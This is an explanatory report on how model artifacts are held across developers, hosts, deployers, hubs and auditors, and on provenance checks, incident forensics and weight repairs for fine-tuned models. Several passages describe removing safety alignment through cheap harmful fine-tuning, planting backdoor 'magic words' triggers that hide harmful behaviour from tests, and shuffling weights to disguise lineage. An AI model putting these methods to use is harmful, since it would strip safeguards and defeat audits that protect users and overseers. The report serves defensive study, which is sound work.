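# Who holds a model's weights, checkpoints and data, and which safety measures each party can apply

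## Model artifacts, the parties that hold them, and the main ways models are deployed

A model artifact is anything that building or running an AI model produces and that a safety method may later need. The best known is the file of weights, the billions of numbers that determine how a language model turns input text into output text. Other artifacts include the training data, checkpoints (earlier saved copies of the weights), the numbers a model computes while it answers, and the records of its use. One party seldom holds all of them. One company may train a model, another may run it in a data centre, and a third may adapt it and sell the result, while the auditor who has to assess that result can use it only through a chat window. Every method of making a trained model safer works on some artifact, so the artifacts a party holds limit which safeguards it can apply.

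### One model from pretraining to use

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng et al., 2023) describes a hypothetical chatbot for high-school students, which a company builds by adapting another company's language model. The model's developer first collects pretraining data, a very large body of text, and adjusts the weights until the model predicts the next word or piece of a word well. The developer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during pretraining. The one from the end of pretraining is the base checkpoint. It continues whatever text it receives, including text that asks for something dangerous.

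The developer then trains the model to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests. Training it to refuse requires safety data, such as the set that Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) built in *When Safety Routing Breaks* from roughly 10,000 harmful prompts and refusals written by GPT-4o. This training produces the aligned checkpoint, which is the version the developer normally releases. Some methods for repairing a model require a safety vector, which is calculated by subtracting the base weights from the aligned ones. Customers may therefore later want the base weights, which they won't have if the developer releases only the aligned checkpoint.

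The tutoring company then trains the aligned checkpoint further on its own fine-tuning data, say pupils' questions (x) with the answers a good teacher would give (y). Training adjusts the weights θ to minimize the average of −log π(y | x; θ), where π(y | x; θ) is the probability the model assigns to the teacher's answer. The formula has no separate term for refusals, so if the data contain none, nothing in the training preserves the model's existing refusal behavior.

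Full fine-tuning can change every weight and produces a checkpoint as large as the original. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) uses fewer computing resources because it freezes the original weights and learns a small addition to them. For a weight matrix W, LoRA learns two thin matrices, B and A, and the model uses W + BA in place of W. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and the shorter side of B and A is 16, the two matrices hold 131,072 numbers in total, less than 1% of W's 16.8 million. The company can keep these numbers in a separate file, called an adapter, and attach or remove it at will, but the adapter needs the original checkpoint to work.

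When a pupil types a question, the model computes activations, the intermediate numbers in each of its layers, and then logits, the scores for every possible next piece of text. Logits convert directly into output probabilities. Activations are lost after the answer unless the software stores them, so probes, small classifiers that read activations for signs of deception or misuse, must run while the model is answering or on stored activations. The prompts, the company's standing instructions to the model, the answers, and logs of each request's time and account usually remain.

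### The parties

The developer trains the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes outside audits of the leading AI companies, also counts anyone who significantly extends a model's capabilities as a developer. It excludes fine-tuning services, which only run the machines on which customers fine-tune models. The host operates the serving stack, the machines and software that run the model and handle its inputs, outputs, filters and logs. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) lists insiders and operators among the possible attackers because they have privileged access to logs, prompts, model versions or deployment settings.

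The deployer offers the model to its own users. In the example, the tutoring company is the deployer and the pupils are the end users. A model hub stores and distributes models that others made. An auditor examines a model or a company from outside and has access to whatever the other parties agree to show.

One company can fill several of these roles. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) announced a model with 975 billion parameters (weights) that the company trained from scratch, released in full, uploaded to the model hub Hugging Face and offered for fine-tuning on its own service, Tinker. Anyone assigning safeguards has to consider what a company does with a particular model, because its general line of business is a poor guide to the roles it fills.

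### The arrangements

In the simplest arrangement, the developer keeps the weights and hosts the model. Everyone else sends text to the model and gets text back through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software connect to the model.

A fine-tuning service lets the customer change the model as well. To fine-tune OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, Qi and colleagues uploaded a dataset, and OpenAI trained the model on its own machines. They received an address for querying the new version but not its weights, and the only training setting they controlled was the number of passes over the data. Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) describes a service that leaves far more to the customer, who supplies the training code and the rewards as well as the data. A provider can also close its fine-tuning service. OpenAI has restricted self-serve fine-tuning, and according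 to a notice that a customer quotes in the forum thread *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, active customers can start new jobs only until January 6, 2027. Their existing fine-tuned models keep running until OpenAI retires the base model.

Under cloud hosting, a cloud company runs a model that someone else may have developed. Microsoft, for instance, lets customers fine-tune OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on data they upload. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes managed hosting, where another organisation is responsible for the infrastructure, from self-hosting, where users run the model on their own hardware or on machines they rent. A company that loads open weights onto rented cloud machines is therefore self-hosting, and it can read the activations and decide what to log.

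Under an on-premise licence, a closed model runs on machines in the customer's building or private network. The customer can then keep its prompts and logs in-house, which is often why it wants this arrangement. The developer still owns the weights but may no longer see how the customer uses them.

With open weights, anyone may download the model and change it. In August 2026, the American legal-technology company Harvey announced Harvey Tenet, which it had trained on top of the Chinese open model Kimi K3 (钛媒体, *OpenAI的“亲儿子”，想要用中国开源模型拿回自主权*, 2026). But not everyone who may download a model has the hardware to run it. Solaiman and colleagues calculated that Llama 3.1 405B, even at reduced numerical precision, needs at least eight graphics processors at about $25,000 each, or $200,000 before the cost of servers. Much smaller models run on a personal computer.

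A model hub holds copies of weights and adapters, along with their uploaders' descriptions. Unless it also runs the models, it has no prompts, activations or usage logs, so it cannot see how most downloaded models are used.

### Four kinds of access

Auditors have their own vocabulary for how much of a system an outsider can examine. The definitions below follow Brundage and colleagues.

| Access | What the examiner can use |
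|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs of the examiner's choice and the outputs they produce |
| Grey-box | The above, plus a partial view of the system's operation, such as its chain-of-thought (written intermediate reasoning), output probabilities or some activations |
| White-box | The above, plus all activations, the weights and the architecture |
| Outside-the-box | Training data and details, source code, documentation, logs, versions with minimal refusals, custom fine-tuning and the organisation's records |

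White-box access includes grey-box access, which includes black-box access. Outside-the-box access is separate, which helps describe parties whose access to a model differs from their access to its data. Someone who downloads open weights has white-box access but may never see any of the training data. A fine-tuning customer may have only black-box access to the model but hold the whole fine-tuning dataset. (The glossary in *Frontier AI Auditing*, unlike its table, counts training data as white-box, which would obscure this difference in both cases.) Auditors have had the least access. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues wrote that outside evaluators rarely, if ever, received model internals or training data, and that many worked through public APIs or had only a short time before a release.

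### Why a released model may need repair

A checkpoint that refuses harmful requests at release may stop refusing after a customer fine-tunes it, even if the customer neither intends nor notices the change. In an early demonstration, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat for a single pass on Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions with answers. They tested the models on 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibit, and had GPT-4 score the answers for harm from 1 to 5. The share of answers that scored 5 rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2-7b-Chat. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally led to more harmful answers.

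Newer open models have the same weakness. In September 2026 Guo and colleagues reported that full fine-tuning on just 100 Alpaca examples raised the share of unsafe answers from 6.2% to 75.4% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and from 7.3% to 63.6% for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. (They used a different automated judge from Qi and colleagues, so the two sets of figures do not line up exactly.)

To explain why so little data has so large an effect, Guo and colleagues measure how sensitive refusals are to changes in the weights. For a block of weights, they take the gradient g of the log-probability of a refusal, which gives the direction in which small changes to the weights affect that refusal most, and average the matrix g gᵀ over many harmful prompts. The largest eigenvalue of this average measures how strongly refusals react to a change in the most sensitive direction. After fine-tuning on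 the 100 examples, it had grown 11.2-fold in one component of the final layer, but only about 1.2-fold in a comparison that used science questions. The model's internal representation of a harmful request seems to survive fine-tuning. When the researchers copied the final layer's activations from the aligned Llama into the fine-tuned one, at the point where the answer begins, they restored 96.9% of the original margin between the scores for refusing words and complying words. They argue that fine-tuning disturbs the last step, in which the model turns recognition of a harmful request into a refusal.

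The 75.4% figure needs some caution because the five passes of full fine-tuning that produced it also cut Llama's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, from 68.6% to 55.0%. With 5,000 examples the score fell to 28.0%, hardly better than guessing among four answers, and a company that tested such a model would be unlikely to release it. With LoRA, only 2.4% of answers were unsafe after 100 examples, but 44.8% were unsafe after 5,000, while the MMLU score was still 65.3%. This last result is probably more worrying for real deployments, because a company that checked only its model's general ability would notice little wrong.

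Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) found a less regular pattern in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*. They trained four small open models with LoRA on tasks with checkable answers, and asked them 1,840 safety questions after each pass through the training data. Safety generally fell in the first two passes and then improved. Both 8-billion-parameter models ended about as safe as they began, and only a 1-billion-parameter Llama became more harmful on average. Some of the apparent harm was measurement error. Models trained on multiple-choice questions replied to safety questions with a single letter, and Llama Guard, the classifier that graded the replies, marked many of these as unsafe.

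The effect also occurs in audio models. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports jailbreak success rates of up to 87.12% after fine-tuning on harmless audio, although a filter had selected that audio from larger datasets. Some loss of safety behavior is common, but its size depends on the model, the data and the training method, so a developer cannot certify in advance what a customer's training will do. Someone has to test each fine-tuned version and read a sample of its answers as well as the automated score.

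### Cooperative and hostile holders

A few safety examples can be enough to undo this kind of damage. Guo and colleagues brought unsafe answers back to 0% with ten safety examples after the 100-example training, and with 50 after the 5,000-example training. The tutoring company could do the same if it knew it had a problem, though Qi and colleagues warn that such a company may trust the original alignment too much to check. The company is a cooperative holder because it has the artifact and would want the safeguard.

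A hostile holder has the same artifact but wants to remove the safeguard. Qi and colleagues also tested this case. With ten openly harmful examples, at a cost of less than $0.20, they raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's share of harmful answers from 1.8% to 88.8%. Equivalent training on Llama-2 raised the share from 0.3% to 50.0% in five weight updates. A holder with that aim will not run even a cheap repair, and the next round of training may undo a repair that someone else made earlier.

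In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) sort attackers by whether they can reach the training data, the weights, a shared adapter or a fine-tuning interface, and they note that defenders intervene at these same points. A method that the customer can apply may therefore offer no protection against the customer.

Testing a model with harmful prompts will often reveal if a customer's careless fine-tuning has made it unsafe, but a hostile customer can hide most of the harmful behavior from such a test. Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to misbehave only when a prompt contained three "magic words". Its answers were harmful 4.2% of the time without those words and 63.3% of the time with them.

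A party may be hostile to one safeguard and not another. A deployer may want its model to refuse questions about weapons but still switch off a filter that slows the service or blocks legitimate medical questions. It therefore helps to ask, for each safeguard, what the party would do if it found that safeguard inconvenient.

A safeguard works against a party that wants to remove it only if that party cannot access it or the safeguard resists removal. A host that keeps the weights can filter prompts, reject a training job or mix safety examples into it, even if the customer objects. These controls can fail, as the magic words show, but the customer cannot delete them. Once a hostile party runs the weights on its own hardware, the developer's filters and logs no longer cover the model, and Solaiman and colleagues describe locally hosted models as hard or impossible to monitor. The developer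 also cannot recall the copies. Any protection still inside the model then depends on its tamper resistance, which is how much further training or editing a safeguard survives.

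## Listing who holds what and checking where a model came from

Anyone assigning safeguards first has to find out which party could apply each one. A table with one row per artifact and one column per party will show this, provided each cell answers four questions:

- Does the party have a copy of the artifact?
- Can it run the model with it?
- Can it change it?
- Do its contracts, the licence and the law permit it to?

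The answers to these four questions often differ for the same party. Suppose the tutoring company fine-tunes a closed model on a cloud host's machines, and the host has licensed the model from its developer. Under its contract, the host may run the weights but not inspect them. The company owns the adapter its training produces but cannot download it. Each cell below gives the answers in the order copy / run / change / permitted.

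| Artifact | Developer | Cloud host | Tutoring company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base checkpoint | Yes / yes / yes / yes | No / no / no / no | No / no / no / no |
| Aligned checkpoint | Yes / yes / yes / yes | Yes / yes / yes / only to run it | No / by API / no / only to query it |
| Adapter | No / no / no / no | Yes / yes / yes / only on the customer's orders | No / by API / by a new training job / yes, as owner |
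| Fine-tuning data | No / no / no / no | Yes / yes / yes / only for the customer's jobs | Yes / by API / yes / yes |

The host is able to attach a probe to this model, but its contract forbids it. Changing the contract would let the host do so. The company, however, has no copy of its own adapter, and someone would have to give it the file. Only the developer has both checkpoints needed to calculate a safety vector, but it doesn't have the adapter that may need repair. If a party might be hostile, the fourth answer offers little protection and the first three matter most.

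A party that holds a complete copy of a model may still be unable to use it without the developer. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes a release in which users receive an encrypted model and only the developer can encrypt inputs for it. Existing tools for this handle only models with tens of millions of parameters, so the case is rare for now.

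The table is also reliable only if each name in its first column, such as "aligned checkpoint", refers to one exact version, and someone has checked that the file or service is that version.

### Hashes, signatures and stated lineage

A cryptographic hash is a short string computed from a file, and any change to the file produces a different string. If the hash of a company's copy of a model file matches the one the developer published, the two files are the same. A digital signature also shows who published the file. OpenSSF, the Open Source Security Foundation, offers a tool for signing models of any format or size. In the tool's signing format, as NVIDIA describes it, the publisher lists the hashes of all the model's files, including weights and configuration, and signs the list. According to OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025), NVIDIA's and Google's model hubs have adopted the format.

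Hash and signature checks require the model's files and a hash or key from a trustworthy source, so a customer with only API access cannot use them. They also fail after any change to the weights, as *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) points out, so a fine-tuned model never matches its parent. A valid signature shows only that nobody has altered the model since the publisher signed it, not that the model is safe.

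To learn where a modified model came from, most people rely on what the uploader wrote. According to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*, uploaders can name a base model, and the site then infers whether the new model is an adapter, a merge, a quantized (lower-precision) copy or a fine-tune. Uploaders can leave the field empty, and nobody verifies what they enter. Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024), in *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, found that over 60% of models on the site lacked information about their origins.

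Misidentifying a model's parent can undermine a safeguard. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) cites a method for detecting backdoors (hidden triggers for bad behavior) that relies on the base model's weights and works less well without them. It also cites evidence that adversarial prompts optimized on a parent transfer better to its descendants than prompts optimized on unrelated models.

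### Tests that compare weights

The most rigorous test of whether two models share an origin compares the order of their hidden units. Each layer contains thousands of these units, and their order is arbitrary because swapping two units along with their connections leaves the output unchanged. Every newly initialized model has its own random order, which fine-tuning preserves. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, match each unit in one model to a similar unit in the other and measure whether the matches fall in the same order. If the two models began from separate random weights, the matching is a random shuffle. The test can therefore give an exact p-value for each layer, the probability that independent models would agree at least this closely. The researchers then combine the p-values across layers.

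The method identified all 69 related pairs among the 210 possible pairs of 21 models with the same architecture. One of the related models, Llemma, had been trained on 750 billion more tokens (pieces of text) since Llama 2. The method also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, shares its origin with Llama 2-70B.

The test needs both sets of weights, and a dishonest uploader can defeat it by shuffling the hidden units after fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues therefore built a second version that matches units separately in two parts of a layer. An uploader would have to shuffle both parts identically to keep the model working. This version also works across different architectures, and it still detected the relationship after Zhu and colleagues retrained individual layers from scratch. It has no guaranteed p-value, but its scores behaved like p-values on the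 141 independent pairs. Thakur and Khoury calculate a different score that shuffling doesn't affect, but it requires compatible architectures, and they trained only small models for their controlled tests.

None of these tests detects distillation, in which someone trains a new model on another model's answers. The new model may copy the original model's behavior, including bad behavior, without inheriting any of its weights.

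An ordinary user can now run a simpler check. The tool in *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) reads 100 to 300 MB of a 7-billion-parameter model, which is about 15 GB in full, and compares the sample with 37 known base models. In a test with eight candidate parents, it picked the right one for all 13 models and made no false matches in 107 comparisons. It can also estimate how much each parent contributed to a merged model, whose weights are a weighted average of its parents' weights. For Monarch-7B, it came within 0.011 of the published proportions. However, if the true parent is missing from the candidates, the tool may spread the proportions over more distant ancestors.

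Bin Adil and Aamir also recount a dispute from July 2025 that shows why a similarity score needs a baseline. An anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between a weight statistic in Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and the same statistic in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Huawei denied that its model was derived from Alibaba's. People argued about the number for days before anyone compared it with the 0.3 to 0.7 typical of unrelated models. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool reports a match only at an estimated probability of 0.90 or more, because they consider a false accusation the worst error. A company checking whether its model descends from one with a known backdoor should probably investigate at a much lower probability.

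### Which model came first

Knowing that two models share an origin doesn't show which one is the parent. To reconstruct family trees, Horwitz and colleagues link the models whose weights are closest, then infer the direction of each link from the number of extreme weight values. These values become more common during pretraining and less common during fine-tuning. On collections of 105 image models, they recovered 94% of parent-child links after full fine-tuning and 96% to 100% after LoRA. They had to know whether each model came from general or specialized training, and the method doesn't yet fully handle merged models.

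Ogawa and colleagues infer which model was fine-tuned from which without using the weights. Fine-tuning raises the probability a model assigns to its training examples, and models later fine-tuned from it retain part of the increase. By comparing these probabilities across models, they identified the correct parent 74% of the time, against about 17% by chance in a tree of seven models. They designed the method partly for companies that outsource fine-tuning and receive only an API. But such a company would need the probabilities the models assign to chosen texts, a list of all the fine-tuning tasks and access to every model in the tree. Even then, about one parent in four would be wrong, so the result would be a reason to question the vendor but well short of proof.

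### Tests through an API

If the API returns only text, the main evidence left is how closely the model's output matches another model's. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that sends a suspect model and its supposed parent the same random prompts and counts how often they choose the same next token. The test then checks whether the suspect agrees with the parent more often than with unrelated control models. On more than 600 models, 90% to 95% of the relationships the test reported were real, and it found 80% to 90% of all the real ones.

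The controls are essential because similarity alone can mislead. Zhu and colleagues found that two independently trained models produced outputs closer to Llama 2's than CodeLlama did, even though CodeLlama is descended from Llama 2. Nikolić and colleagues warn that heavy fine-tuning, poorly chosen controls or deliberate disguise can defeat their test. The largest models they tried had only 4 billion parameters.

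The original developer can run a stronger test. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes one that relies on models remembering text from late in training better than text from early on. The developer measures the probability the suspect model assigns to examples from the original training run and checks whether it is higher for examples that came later. Because the developer shuffled the data, an independent model could show this pattern only by chance. The test gave p-values of about one in 100 million or lower for all but six of more than 40 fine-tuned models. It needs the training data in its original order, so the ordered data deserves its own row in the custody table. A customer or regulator who wants such a test usually has to ask the developer to run it.

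### Watermarks

A watermark is a signal that the developer adds to the model before release. Some watermarks are embedded in the weights to prove ownership. *Functional Subspace Watermarking for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that fine-tuning, quantization, pruning (removing weights) or distillation often erases earlier watermarks of this kind. *SEAL* (2025) reports a more durable design. In its tests, an average of 0.95% of the signature's bits were wrong after such attacks when the tester had the weights. Casper and colleagues still regard durability as an open problem, particularly when someone combines several modifications.

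Other watermarks appear in the text a model writes. *OpenMarkX* (Xue, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to favor certain words according to a secret rule, so that its owner can recognize its output even if someone else runs it. Before any fine-tuning, the owner detects 92% of marked texts with a 1% false-alarm rate. Even with a 5% false-alarm rate allowed, detection falls to 70% after 300 steps of fine-tuning and 37% after 1,500, compared with 48% and 23% for the best earlier methods. Because fine-tuning can weaken the watermark this much, its absence is poor evidence that a model has a different origin.

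Most models probably have no watermark. Casper and colleagues examined the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded open model families of 2025 and found no mention of any provenance technique, though a developer may use one without reporting it.

### What each party can establish after an incident

Custody also limits what anyone can learn after a model causes harm. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, set out what an investigator can do at each stage with each kind of access. They define these terms differently from Brundage and colleagues. Their white-box access includes the training data, and their grey-box access means having the deployer's records but not the model's internals.

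| Phase | White-box | Grey-box | Black-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Weights, checkpoints, training data, settings and logs | Prompts, logs, retrieval store, tool calls and configuration | Inputs, outputs and timing |
| Preservation | Hash and sign weights and data; keep checkpoints | Take dated snapshots of records that keep changing | Keep transcripts, times and the reported version |
| Analysis | Trace behavior to training data; compare weights; inspect activations | Match logs to prompts and retrieved text; replay inputs where possible | Probe behavior; build a substitute model |
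| Reporting | Causal account that others can reproduce | Partial reconstruction and probable cause | Behavioral findings with low confidence |

(A retrieval store is a collection of documents from which the software adds relevant passages to the prompt.)

The running example is a hypothetical financial firm that deploys another company's AI assistant. Over several weeks, the assistant steers clients toward a fraudulent product, then triggers an unauthorized transaction. The firm has the logs and the retrieval store. It finds that a suspicious document in the store doesn't reproduce the behavior on its own and that the transaction checks ran as configured, which supports a medium-confidence finding. The provider, which has the weights and training data, traces the behavior with high confidence to poisoned fine-tuning examples. The regulator can show that the assistant behaved harmfully but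 can't tell whether the cause was the model or its inputs. By then, the provider has updated the model.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun assigned these confidence levels themselves, and nobody has tested their process on a set of real investigations. They caution that methods for tracing a large model's behavior to its training data are often approximate. In a real case, the provider would be investigating its own possible fault, so a regulator would want someone else to repeat the analysis.

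Some evidence disappears within milliseconds, while other evidence lasts for years. The two researchers rank it from most to least volatile:

1. Activations and other working data in the processors' memory
2. The full text given to the model, including system prompt and retrieved passages
3. Network traffic and tool calls in transit
4. The server's main memory and the state of running agent software
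5. Logs of requests and answers
6. The retrieval store
7. Saved tool-call records and agent memory
8. Checkpoints and weights
9. Training data and the record of how the developer made the model

An investigator should collect whatever evidence they can get, in this order. The party that first notices harm usually has access to the evidence near the top of the list, which survives only if someone was already recording it. The durable evidence at the bottom often explains the cause better, but the provider usually holds it.

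### What to save before an incident

The deployer should at least save the full text of each request as the model received it, along with the answer, time, tool calls, sampling settings and reported model version. Logging only the user's question is not enough, because the cause of a problem may be in a retrieved passage. For the same reason, the deployer should keep dated snapshots of the retrieval store. Saving activations is less important, because a party that has saved the weights and the full text can recompute them, apart from small numerical differences.

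Many teams fail to record the base version. Attaching an adapter to a later release with the same name as its original base may produce a different model without any error message. *Model Publishing & Model Cards* (2026) tells publishers to state the exact base model and revision, and the chat template (the format in which the software presents a conversation). Recording a hash of the base files is safer still, because an uploader can replace files under an old name.

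Teams also overwrite checkpoints to save disk space. If the tutoring company keeps only its final version, it cannot tell whether refusals weakened in the first pass through the data or the fifth, and it has no earlier version to roll back to. It should keep the checkpoint from before fine-tuning and every version that pupils have used, each with its training data and settings.

A similar loss occurs when the company merges an adapter into the model, storing the sum W + BA as a single matrix, and deletes the separate adapter file, perhaps because one file is easier to deploy. If it still has the original weights W, it can subtract them from the merged matrix to recover the change, apart from rounding. Without W, it can't detach the adapter or see what the fine-tuning altered. The adapter file is small, so there is little reason to delete it.

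The provider of a closed model may also change it without telling customers. Sharif, in a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, lists the silent substitution of weaker models as a threat and proposes that providers sign each output with details of the model that produced it. The draft is one person's proposal and is not a standard. Dehghantanha and Homayoun also say that a tool for verifying which exact model version produced an answer is missing.

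Until providers offer one, the customer can request a fixed version where the API allows it and send the same few hundred prompts every week. Individual answers vary by chance, but a sudden shift in the refusal rate suggests something has changed. The customer still cannot rerun a model the provider has deleted, so the contract should require the provider to keep each retired version and the customer's adapters for a stated period, and to make them available to an investigator.

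## Repairing a fine-tuned model's weights

Suppose the tutoring company tests its model and finds that it now answers harmful requests. The company could start again from the aligned checkpoint and mix safety examples into its training data, but it would have to repeat all the fine-tuning, and a later owner of the model may not have the data. A weight repair instead changes the finished model, often within minutes. Depending on the method, the repairer must have another version of the same model, a few examples, or a patch that someone else has prepared.

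### Repairs that compare two versions of a model

Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, repair a model by adding a safety vector to its weights. They call the method RESTA:

repaired = fine-tuned + λ × (aligned − unaligned)

The arithmetic runs separately for each weight, and λ sets the strength of the repair. (Bhardwaj and colleagues write it as γ and set it to 0.5.)

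In a hypothetical model with only two weights, the aligned version is (1.0, 2.0) and an unaligned version is (0.6, 2.2), so the safety vector is (0.4, −0.2). Fine-tuning on pupils' questions moves the aligned weights to (0.8, 2.9). In this example, the rise in the second weight taught the model algebra, and the fall in the first weakened its refusals. With λ = 0.5, the repair adds (0.2, −0.1) and gives (1.0, 2.8). This returns the first weight to its aligned value and removes a ninth of the second weight's gain. With λ = 2, the result is (1.6, 2.5), which pushes the first weight past its aligned value and removes almost half of the second weight's gain. In a real model nobody knows what each of the billions of weights does, so the repairer has to choose λ by testing both safety and performance on the task.

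The base checkpoint could serve as the unaligned version, but the training that turns it into the aligned checkpoint usually teaches helpfulness as well as safety, so the difference between the two checkpoints reflects both. Bhardwaj and colleagues instead made an unaligned version by training Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful questions with compliant answers, which removes refusals but leaves most other abilities intact. RESTA therefore doesn't need a published base checkpoint, but someone has to train a deliberately unsafe model and then guard or delete it.

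The team tested RESTA on versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat fine-tuned for Chinese, Hindi, English, code and math. On the team's own 550-question safety test, RESTA cut the average share of unsafe answers from 33.6% to 13.2% in models fine-tuned with LoRA and from 22.2% to 4.7% in fully fine-tuned models. The original aligned model's share was 2.2%. The 100 questions used to make the safety vector came from this test, so results on other questions are better evidence. On one such set, HarmfulQA, the share fell from 18.2% to 5.9% in the LoRA models. RESTA lowered task scores by about 2.4% on average with LoRA and 0.5% with full fine-tuning. The repair was weaker in Vietnamese, where LoRA models still gave unsafe answers 27.4% of the time, down from 53.6%. A company whose users write in several languages should test the repaired model in each.

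Safe LoRA, which Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, introduced, also compares an aligned model with an unaligned one, but it edits the adapter and adds no vector. It works layer by layer:

1. Subtract the unaligned weights from the aligned weights to get a matrix V.
2. Calculate C = VVᵀ / ‖V‖, where ‖V‖ is the square root of the sum of V's squared entries.
3. Multiply the adapter's change to that layer, ΔW, by C. The product favors the part of ΔW that lies along the directions in which alignment changed the layer most.
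4. Measure the cosine similarity between ΔW and CΔW, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. If it is below a threshold, use CΔW in place of ΔW. Otherwise leave the layer alone.

C is a shortcut for the exact projection matrix, V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ, which took about 250 times as long to calculate and gave no better results.

In the most realistic test, Hsu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat with LoRA on 1,000 dialogue summaries and 100 harmful examples. The model then failed to refuse 45.5% of harmful prompts. Safe LoRA lowered this rate to 8.8% by changing about 11% of the layers, while the summarization score fell from 50.7% to 49.8%. After training on the harmless Alpaca data, Safe LoRA lowered the rate of failed refusals from 86.7% to 6.7%. Llama-3-8B-Instruct needed changes to about 35% of its layers. The repairer can also apply the method to full fine-tuning by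 projecting the difference between the fine-tuned and original weights.

Hsu and colleagues attribute these results to V capturing a safety-related direction. However, swapping the aligned and unaligned models leaves C unchanged, so the formula does not distinguish changes toward safety from changes away from it. Some of the benefit may come from shrinking the adapter in the layers where it deviated most.

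The choice of unaligned model seems to matter little. Hsu and colleagues normally use the published base checkpoint, but they got very similar harmfulness scores with a version they had made unsafe themselves. *SafeMERGE* (2025) rebuilt Safe LoRA for several Llama and Qwen models. It tried both the Qwen-2 base model and a version tuned on 500 safety examples as the source of the direction, and most of the projections were identical.

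Adding a safety vector can make one model safer and another less safe. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *ENCHTABLE* that RESTA cut a coding model's rate of unsafe answers from 80.2% to 2.0% but raised a medical model's from 8.3% to 23.3%. Their method, EnchTable, tries to make a purer vector and add it more selectively. The repairer needs the model as it was before fine-tuning and a well-aligned surrogate model with the same architecture, but not the customer's training data or a record of the training.

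To make the vector, EnchTable trains a linear approximation of the model:

f(x; θ₀ + Δ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · Δ

Here θ₀ is the starting weights, Δ the change that training makes, and ∇f the rate at which the output changes with each weight. Changes learned in this approximation tend to interfere less with one another, so Δ should carry less besides safety. EnchTable then scales the vector in two stages, one coarse and one fine, to limit the damage to the model's task. Wu and colleagues report that the medical model ended with 0.2% unsafe answers. (A summary table in their paper prints 23.3% for EnchTable too, which is RESTA's figure and probably a copying error.)

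### Repairs that need only the fine-tuned model

Some repairs need no other version of the model. *Antidote* (Huang, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2024) deletes the weights that seem most involved in harmful answers. The repairer runs harmful examples through the fine-tuned model and scores each weight w by multiplying its size by the size of its input X, or |w| × ‖X‖. The repairer then averages the scores over the examples and sets the highest-scoring weights to zero, by default the top 20%. This takes a little over two minutes on one processor.

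After training on 5,000 examples, a fifth of them harmful, Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers 79.4% of the time. Antidote reduced this modestly, to 64.6%, while accuracy at judging whether a text is positive or negative fell from 95.2% to 93.4%. When the training data contained nothing harmful, Antidote did not help (52.3% before, 52.9% after). These rates are high partly because Huang and colleagues had aligned the model themselves with only 5,000 safety examples. Deleting a quarter of the weights lowered the share of harmful answers to 57%, but accuracy fell to 80%.

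Huang and colleagues consider the harmful examples necessary, but their comparison gives only weak support for this. Compared with scoring the weights on 1,000 harmful examples, the share of harmful answers was just 1.1 points higher when they used harmless data, and 2.8 points higher when they used no data and ranked the weights by size alone. Much of Antidote's effect may therefore come from deleting large weights in general. A repairer who has no harmful examples can do nearly as well, but the repair probably helps little in either case.

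Retraining the model briefly on refusals, as Guo and colleagues did with ten examples, has given much larger improvements. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) needed only one example, a question about bypassing security checks paired with a short refusal. They trained on it ten times, which took one or two minutes. The table shows the share of harmful prompts that got a harmful answer after training on 100 harmful examples.

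| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | After one-shot repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |

The repair also worked after harmless fine-tuning. For a Llama model trained on school math problems, which is close to the tutoring company's case, harmful answers fell from 7.6% to 0% and math accuracy stayed at 84.9%. The repair also suppressed hidden "magic words" triggers. With the trigger in the prompt, harmful answers fell from 92.7% to 0% for Llama and to 10.6% for Qwen.

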